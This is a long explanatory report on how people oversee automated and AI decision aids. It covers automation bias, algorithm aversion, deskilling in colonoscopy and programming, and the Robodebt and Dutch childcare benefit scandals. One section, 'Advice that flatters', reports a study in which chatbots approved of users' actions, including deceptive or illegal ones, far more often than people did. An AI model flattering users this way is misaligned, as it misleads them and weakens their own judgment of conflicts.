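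The first clerk can tell good advice from bad to some extent, since she is four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. But right recommendations are nine times as common, so she would have to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong one to improve accuracy. In general, this ratio has to exceed p/(1 − p), where p is the share of recommendations that are right, and that threshold rises steeply as machines improve. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99, and even the second clerk, whose ratio is 35, would lower accuracy from 99% to 97.7%. We should therefore expect a lie detector to become less accurate once people may overrule it, unless those people are very good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a problem for laws that rely on human review to catch errors.

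Two published experiments report enough figures to apply the formula to real people. In Skitka's simulation, the aid was right on 88 of 100 events. The students acted correctly on about 94% of those and made errors on 53% of the other 12, counting both kinds of error. Their total of 88.67 was less than one point above what the aid would have scored alone. They probably lost many of the points because they were too busy to press buttons in time, not because they rejected the aid's advice.

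In the other experiment, reported in *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 298 people recruited online, who played staff in a university support office. Each participant saw the grades, family background and fee payments of 15 real students and predicted who would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Participants agreed with the AI 73.3% of the time and were right 73% of the time. Together, these figures imply that they accepted about 82% of the right advice and 51% of the wrong advice.

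| | p | a | b | Machine alone | Machine and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clerk | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% | 87.5% |
| Second clerk | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 90% | 95.2% |
| Cockpit simulation | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 88% | 88.7% |
| Predicting dropouts | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 73% | 73% |

In both experiments the people did a lot of work and the result was about as accurate as the machine alone.

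The model treats all errors as equally bad, but in cancer screening a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second examination, so a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy could still be worth having if she catches the most serious errors. The model also holds a and b fixed as p changes, but if people check better machines less, b will rise along with p, which further weakens the case for routine review. Finally, it leaves out reasons for review other than accuracy, such as giving a refused applicant someone to argue with.

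### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for CNIL, describes 2015 experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes tended to choose the human, who in some cases made up to twice as many errors. They forgave the human's mistakes more easily.

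Aversion to a machine's advice can reduce accuracy more than automation bias does. If the machine is right 90% of the time, a clerk who accepts all its recommendations is also right 90% of the time. But if she starts to reject 30% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones after one embarrassing mistake, she catches most of its errors while the joint accuracy falls to 69%.

Other experiments have found that people follow algorithms too readily, a tendency some researchers call algorithm appreciation. This may be compatible with algorithm aversion if people start out fairly trusting and lose that trust after seeing an error. Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Barot also notes that aversion doesn't appear in tasks such as calculation, where everyone knows machines are better.

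Barot describes a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. They did about as well with recommendations from a machine-learning system as without them, and in both cases worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, clinicians who saw its advice did worse than those who hadn't. They must therefore have ignored some good recommendations and followed some bad ones. Clinicians who were more familiar with such systems followed them less often whether or not the advice was correct, which shows scepticism rather than good judgment.

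*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to GPT-4, a model several generations behind current ones, had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. That difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

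People seem to notice when a machine has influenced their judgment, but not whether it has made them more or less accurate. Of the 185 medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did.

### Remedies that failed, backfired or helped

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. In this two-step workflow, a loan clerk records her own view of an application, sees the machine's score and then makes a final decision. Earlier experiments were encouraging. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that committing to an answer first reduced overreliance. In another, veterinary radiologists who committed to an answer first agreed with the machine less often.

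Spillner and colleagues assigned about half of their participants to this workflow and found the opposite. These participants' odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high as those of participants who saw the advice immediately. The two-step group was right 67% of the time before seeing the advice, and changed their answer in 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a file were more open to a second opinion. I would be careful with this result, because everyone saw the same four wrong recommendations, and four other student files might have led to a different result. But it does show that the two-step workflow isn't a dependable fix.

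Explanations didn't help there either. Showing some participants the three facts that supposedly mattered most to the AI's prediction had no significant effect on how often they followed wrong advice. It did affect how much they said they trusted the system, but stated trust correlated only weakly (0.25) with agreement with the AI. A bank will therefore learn little about how its clerks use a score by asking how much they trust it.

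Telling people about a system's weaknesses also had modest effects. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 British adults one of five introductions to an AI system that assesses moles for skin cancer. The frankest introduction showed that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the result a lot. Participants then judged 15 cases and rated how much they trusted each prediction. The frankest introduction shifted these ratings on some measures compared with an introduction without examples. It had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole once the analysis accounted for people's general attitude to AI.

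Ventura and colleagues had also expected people's trust to become more accurate over the 15 cases, but found no evidence that it did. This is not very surprising, because participants never learned which predictions were correct. Many reviewers don't learn this at work either. For example, a clerk who refuses a loan will never find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The experiment measured only trust, so it doesn't show whether the warning would have changed any decisions.

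Showing an AI's confidence in its advice might direct people's attention to the doubtful cases. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. When right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When this was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points. In the reversed condition, people more often abandoned correct answers for confident wrong ones, and they mostly kept their own wrong answers when the AI gave the right answer with low confidence.

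A real confidence score probably could not achieve the full 20 points. In the well-matched cases the label practically revealed whether the advice was right, while a good real system that reports 90% confidence will still be wrong one time in ten. The puzzles also differed between the conditions, and some may have been harder. The danger of bad scores is easier to believe, because participants had no way of knowing the confidence was misleading.

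It is unclear how much training helps. All 44 physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output, and planted errors still misled them. But Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without fully protecting them. The evidence on accountability is also unclear. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told checked more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people.

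The most promising result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026). In this trial, 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from a newer ChatGPT model, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

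The traffic light showed the average rating of three language models from different families. This may be a good idea, but it makes physicians depend on more machines. ChatGPT did not make the planted errors itself, and other models may spot them quite easily. They could be much worse at spotting mistakes that all language models tend to make, and a green light on such a mistake might mislead physicians more than no light at all.

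### Experienced staff at work

Machines in these experiments are wrong far more often than most employers would tolerate. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, as was half the advice for Fregosi's puzzles. Researchers use high error rates because realistic ones would require thousands of cases, but this makes the results hard to apply to real workplaces. People who see frequent errors may become more suspicious than they would at work, so the experiments could understate automation bias. They could also overstate it, since accepting wrong advice in an online study harms nobody. Sánchez concludes that the mammography experiment shows radiologists are susceptible, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening.

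Results from actual screening are much more favourable to AI support. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, more than 105,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would reveal what the readers had missed, were no more common with AI support. Some readers may well have missed cancers because the system did not flag them. If so, the system's help in finding other cancers more than made up for those misses, much as automated help did for Skitka's students.

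Most experiments also last about an hour, while staff use a system for years. In that time they may learn that it struggles with certain scanners or kinds of customer, but they may also stop checking its answers. Barot's review suggests that people are more likely to follow the machine when deadlines are short or when they could be blamed for overriding it. Few laboratory studies include pressures such as a queue of waiting customers or a manager who asks about every override.

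Sánchez proposes that hospitals evaluate whether the rate at which clinicians disagree with a system could serve as a safety indicator. This rate is easy to record but means little on its own. In the example above, the first clerk overrode 65 recommendations in 1,000 and made the bank's decisions worse, while the second overrode 88 and made them much better. A manager who saw only these two figures could not tell that most of the first clerk's overrides were mistakes. To find that out, the bank would have to learn which recommendations were wrong, for instance by planting some files with known errors among the real ones.

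## Losing the ability to decide without the machine

A bank can plant files with known errors to test whether its clerks catch them, but the test doesn't show why a clerk misses one. She may have trusted the automated score too readily, or she may have lost the ability to recognise a bad file because she stopped practising once a machine did the task. This loss is called deskilling, and reminding her to check won't fix it.

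### Bainbridge's argument

Psychologists worried about deskilling long before machines could read loan applications. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at the control rooms of automated industrial plants and argued from three premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens.
2. Skills and knowledge fade when people don't use them.
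3. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually gone wrong.

It follows that operators will be out of practice when the hard case comes.

Most of the detail in the paper supports the second premise. When experienced operators move a plant to a new output level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overshoot, correct too much and overshoot the other way. An expert who has only watched screens for years may do the same, and will then struggle to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge added that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so a classroom course can't replace practice. The first automated plants had the advantage of operators who had once run them by hand, which later generations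 would not have done.

Operators who take over suddenly also lack information. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in within a minute can't do that, however skilled they are.

A bank could run into the same problem. Its software would handle salaried applicants with long records and leave the clerk the unusual applications, such as one from a surgeon who has just moved to town. But clerks used to learn what an unusual file looks like by reading hundreds of ordinary ones, and they would no longer read those.

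### How far practice can help

The first premise doesn't hold everywhere, because some systems can stop. A bank, for example, can stop lending for a day. Where a shutdown is easy and cheap, Bainbridge recommended making it automatic, so that nobody has to take over. Other failures happen too fast for any human response. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for those, and if engineers couldn't build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. The argument therefore applies mainly to systems that can't safely stop, such as an aircraft in flight, but that leave a person some time to act.

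Planned practice is the obvious answer to the second premise, since skills fade only if nobody arranges the practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, if that was impossible, giving them time on a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach a plant's basic behaviour, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Some operators arranged their own practice. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

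Practice helps less with the third premise. Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, and running a plant by hand in normal conditions mostly teaches people to handle those conditions. Trainers can still surprise trainees with known but rare events and teach general strategies for diagnosing unfamiliar ones. Written procedures can't cover everything either. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

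So automation need not deskill people, but keeping their skills up costs money, and the cost may be highest where the machine works best. Operators who deal with alarms every day get their practice on the job at no extra cost. Where operators almost never have to step in, the employer has to pay for all of their practice, and that training budget is easy to cut because it shows little benefit until the system fails.

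### Three effects that look alike

Suppose the bank's scoring system breaks down for a day and three clerks have to assess loans by hand. Marta did this for ten years before the bank introduced the system, but has forgotten how. Jonas joined afterwards and never learned. Ines still knows how, but has got used to skimming files and does so that day too. All three make bad decisions, and a manager who saw only the day's results could not tell why each clerk had made them.

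| | Marta: skill lost | Jonas: skill never acquired | Ines: skill kept but unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could once do the task unaided | Yes | No | Yes |
| If told that today's files really matter | Still does badly | Still does badly | Does well |
| What would help | A refresher and regular practice | Full training | A reason to pay attention |

To tell whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test the same people unaided before and after they use the machine. To tell whether a skill never formed, they need to compare learners who had the machine with learners who didn't. A skill that people have only stopped using should return soon after the machine is gone, or when they have a reason to try.

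*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current data on AI adoption mostly show how people use the skills they already have. They show far less about whether the next generation is developing skills. At the bank, these data would cover Marta and Ines much better than Jonas.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The most widely cited field evidence comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They usually measure quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

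At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marked suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell in all four centres, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

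But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other conditions changed during it. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing different kinds of patients. It is hard to check whether the patients differed, because the reason for the examination is unknown for 37% of them. Rates also fell most at the centres where they were highest initially, as one would expect if those initial rates had been high partly by chance.

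After the system was introduced in the study, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. However, if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, doctors would have found fewer with or without AI, even if their skills had not declined. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination was almost unchanged, but these are rare enough that a real change could have gone unnoticed.

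Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors probably hadn't lost a skill in Marta's sense. Three months is a short time to forget something they had done for decades. They also did 47% of their later examinations without AI, which is far more practice than Bainbridge's short period in each shift. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which sounds more like Ines.

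*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how doctors perform after AI is taken away. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 millimetres or larger.

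| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while using AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly better or worse at working unaided. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. That would fit a skill weakened by disuse, but the trial is too small to tell. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain shrinks to almost nothing once the analysis accounts for which of them did the examinations. They had also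 been practising for well over a year by the final phase and might have been expected to improve, so AI may have prevented some learning even though their rate stayed stable.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed more than 4,700 examinations over three years at a single centre that used AI for some patients. According to an editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had been good at it became better. This counts against the idea that the Polish drop comes from switching between working with and without AI, because doctors who kept switching should then have kept performing badly. The research team included developers of the AI system.

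The detection rate may also be a poor measure of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same Japanese data, reports that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths. If so, a doctor could keep a good detection rate while getting worse at finding the growths that matter most.

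### Programmers who never learned

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is more direct, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had not used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to finish as fast as they could. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

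Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports that the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need most to catch errors in code that AI agents write. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

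Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and found six patterns of use. In three, people mostly let the assistant write or repair the code, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people asked about concepts, requested explanations or made sure they understood the code they had received, and averages ranged from 65% to 86%. This suggests that people can learn with AI if they keep thinking. But each pattern included only about four people, and they chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious programmers to begin with.

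The experiment covered one library, Trio, in one session, with the quiz immediately afterwards. A programmer who kept using Trio might catch up within a week. The instruction to hurry probably also discouraged learning, although many employers give the same instruction. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, and current models would probably save more time on such tasks, making it more tempting to delegate them.

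Two other studies suggest something similar. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had requested help did worse in the final phase, and people requested it more often when it cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, practice records that suggested AI use were associated with slower improvement. This was not true of users linked to two elite competitions, who may have used AI to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practising. The study was observational, so it can't show that AI slowed anyone down.

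Other experiments have found gains. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite one by Lira and colleagues in which people wrote better unaided after practising with AI. They also re-examined a classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help improved students' mathematics practice but lowered their later unaided scores. A version of the AI designed as a tutor avoided much of the loss. The loss was statistically fragile once the analysis allowed for the small number of classes.

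### Critical thinking and autonomy

Loan assessment and programming are fairly specific skills. A broader worry is that people who hand over much of their thinking will get worse at thinking in general. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored much lower on critical thinking. The survey linked the lower scores to cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to an outside aid.

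The survey is weak evidence of harm because the participants assessed themselves. People who often see a chatbot produce a better answer than their own may rate themselves lower without getting worse. The causation could also run the other way. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) notes that students with little confidence are more likely to rely on AI, and that avoiding challenges then reduces their confidence further. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the reasoning of people who use AI differently, before and after a period of months. The logic-puzzle experiment did something similar over a much shorter time.

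The International AI Safety Report, written by Bengio and colleagues with contributions from more than 100 experts, concludes that AI can affect people's autonomy through their cognitive skills, how they form beliefs and preferences, and how they make and act on decisions. The effect varies with the person, the system and the use. Bengio and colleagues see the lack of long-term evidence as a central problem, because without it, temporary adjustment to a new tool is hard to distinguish from lasting change. They consider it highly speculative that individual losses of autonomy could add up to wider damage to society.

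The report uses the Polish study as its main clinical example. It gives the fall in detection as 6%, but the fall was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The Norwegian trial appeared four months after the report, so the case for lasting deskilling is now weaker than the report implies.

Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people. The evidence on companion chatbots is mixed. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness, others find that chatbots reduce it, and at least one found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health.

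The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes some proposals, such as the "reliance drill", in which an organisation checks whether its staff have come to rely on AI too much. Bengio and colleagues also note that people often delegate to AI for convenience, so any rule that makes them work without AI would take away some of the benefit they wanted.

### Advice that flatters

Bainbridge thought operators learn only if they find out how well their actions worked. People also need honest feedback to learn how to handle a quarrel, and chatbots may be bad at giving it because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, including in cases that involved deception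 or illegality. If people approved of 40 actions in 100, the models would approve of about 60.

The Decoder describes one case from the study, in which someone left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

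Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. After one conversation with a flattering model, participants were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

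"Dependence" in the paper's title is a strong word for that last result, because people can want to use a chatbot again and still manage without it. One conversation can't show whether anybody lost the ability to judge a conflict alone. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, so some of them may have apologised the next day anyway. But the results show how dependence could develop. If people prefer the adviser that tells them they are right, they will keep going back to it and get less practice at seeing the other person's side.

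### Do new skills replace old ones?

One reply is that people lose some skills because they are acquiring better ones. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter about the Polish study. Once a machine reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort scanning each image and more effort inspecting the parts of the bowel that are easy to miss and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the machine is absent, degraded or misleading. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

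This is plausible, but the Polish study didn't measure any skills doctors might have gained. In another letter in the same issue, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes a shorter distance over the bowel wall and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. That looks more like waiting for the machine's marks than searching more widely. But eye movements don't show how much of the bowel a doctor brought into view, so they don't refute the idea.

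Replacement and loss both predict that people will do worse at the old task when the machine is off. To tell them apart, researchers would need to look at other things:

- **The new skill.** If doctors have redirected their effort, they should do better at something specific, such as inspecting the whole bowel. Researchers have to name that skill in advance, or almost any change could pass for replacement.
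- **Results with the machine.** Doctor and machine together should do better than the doctor did alone before. In Poland they did not (25.3% against 28.4%), though a change in patients could explain that.
- **Results when the machine is wrong.** A doctor who has learned to supervise the system should notice when it misses a growth. Simply switching it off doesn't test this, because the doctor then knows that no help is coming.
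- **Recovery.** If a few days of unaided work restore the old performance, the skill was probably just unused. If it takes months, more was lost.

All of these measurements require a comparison group, preferably with participants randomly assigned to work with or without AI for several months. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under both conditions. In their reply to the letters, they say their own study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

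But studies of experienced staff can't settle the question for beginners. Marta might give up some of her skill at reading files and become good at questioning the score, because ten years of loans have taught her what a wrong score looks like. Jonas would have to learn to question it without that experience. To test whether he can, the bank could train some new clerks by hand before giving them the score, give it to others from their first day, and see after a year which group catches more wrong scores.

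## When institutions and whole societies depend on the same systems

If a bank finds that its clerks can't spot wrong scores, it can retrain them, and a customer it wrongly refuses can try another bank. People who claim state benefits can't get them from another provider. In Australia and the Netherlands, government agencies used automated systems to look for overpaid benefits. Agencies in both countries wrongly pursued large numbers of people for years, even though government lawyers had raised concerns.

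### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earn in a fortnight, the less they receive for it. The scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, checked these reports against tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report on an investigation of six people involved, describes the process:

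1. The software took a person's earnings for a whole tax year and divided them equally among its 26 fortnights.
2. If this average exceeded what the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the Department of Human Services invited them to prove that they had not under-reported.
3. If they couldn't, the department demanded the supposed overpayment back.

Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then lost his job and lived on benefits until June. He earned A$26,000 in Australia's July-to-June tax year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software applied that average to his 13 fortnights on benefits, for which he had truthfully reported no earnings, and calculated that he had failed to report A$13,000. He might need very old payslips to clear himself, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. An expert who wrote a report on averaging pointed out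 in The Conversation that students were especially exposed, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the public inquiry. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts as well as compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

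Several people and bodies could have stopped the scheme. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director at Human Services who objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts, and a director who agreed but felt under time pressure to push it forward. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging.

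The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal problem. It was one of 51 from the social services portfolio, and the ministers relied on their departments to check it.

By the end of 2016 the press was heavily criticising the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled that inquiry. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister in early 2015, and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services. It also considered the admissible evidence against Withnell and Wilson insufficient to prosecute them.

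Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia points out, but the scheme continued. Winning a case cleared only that person's debt, and the department kept applying the same rule to everyone else. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful, and the government abandoned it two months later. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry, recommended that tribunals publish first-instance decisions with wider legal implications and that the departments bring them to senior officials' attention. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks that competent independent legal advice before the cabinet submission would very likely have prevented the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law.

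### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare allowance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From the early 2010s it used a system that scored recipients by their risk of error or fraud, so staff could examine the riskiest cases. Unlike the Australian software, the system didn't calculate what anyone owed.

The tax authority arrived at these amounts by applying the law strictly. A parent who had received €15,000 but couldn't document a €300 contribution of their own might have to repay all €15,000. Families fell into debts they couldn't repay. Some parents became depressed, there were suicides, and some children ended up in foster care. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had broken privacy law in its handling of applicants' nationality. The system had also used nationality as a risk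 indicator, so it rated some parents as higher risk because they weren't Dutch.

As in Australia, senior officials didn't act on an internal warning. In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised her superiors that the agency had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Parents who went to court usually lost, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment. Parliament, which had passed the law, was slow to question it.

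In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government responded with a "deep feeling of shame" and resigned in January 2021. It offered each wronged parent at least €30,000 and eventually recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, published its report, *Blind to People and the Law*, in February 2024.

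### What automation contributed

One way to separate the machine's part from that of policy and law is to imagine clerks doing the same work by hand.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Averaged incomes and inferred debts | Chose whom to examine |
| What policy added | People had to disprove a debt, sometimes years later | Officials treated small errors as possible fraud |
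| What the law required | Assessment of actual fortnightly income | Full repayment, as courts read it until 2019 |
| What clerks without software would have changed | Far fewer cases, but the same errors | Different families, but equally harsh demands |

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system and thinks the inquiry's key message was that it needed a human in the loop. That would have helped only if the human had been free to reject the method, because a clerk who has to divide annual income by 26 gets the same wrong answer as a computer. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" among the scheme's versions ("PAYG" refers to wages taxed at source), so staff apparently did some of the work themselves at one stage.

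Automation mainly increased the number of reviews. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the plan assumed 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion. If a clerk needed two hours to contact the employer and check each case, the reviews would take about 1,000 people working full-time for a year. Without automation, the department would have had to hire them or review far fewer cases. Clerks who phoned employers would also often have learned what someone had actually earned each fortnight.

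Human Services could have switched the software off at any time, so the department wasn't technically dependent on it. But the government had built the expected savings into its budget, and stopping would have left a shortfall. The Royal Commission also criticised how little interest officials had shown in the scheme's legality.

The two cases call for different remedies. A competent legal check would probably have stopped Robodebt, because the method was unlawful. It would have caught the Dutch use of nationality but perhaps not the ruinous repayments, since the courts were upholding those. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for their technical workings, fairness, bias and usability. Regardless of the court rulings, such a body might have noticed that Dutch parents were losing their homes over missing receipts.

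### Ten employers with one model

A benefits agency can make the same mistake about thousands of people because it alone decides on their benefits. Separate organisations can produce a similar result if they all use the same software.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject a particular good applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten instead use one model that wrongly rejects 20%, it rejects the same people everywhere, so 20% of good applicants get no offer. Good applicants receive two wrongful rejections on average in both cases, but the shared model concentrates all the rejections on the same fifth of good applicants.

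Human reviewers can greatly reduce the share of good applicants rejected by every employer. The first clerk in the earlier loan example caught only one in five of the machine's errors and made the bank's decisions less accurate overall. But if each of the ten employers had a reviewer like her, and the reviewers made their mistakes independently, that share would fall from 20% to about 2%.

| How the ten employers decide | Good applicants rejected by all ten |
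|---|---|
| Independently | About 0.00001% |
| Five use one model and five use another, with independent errors | 4% |
| One model, with a reviewer at each who independently overturns 20% of wrong rejections | About 2% |
| One model | 20% |

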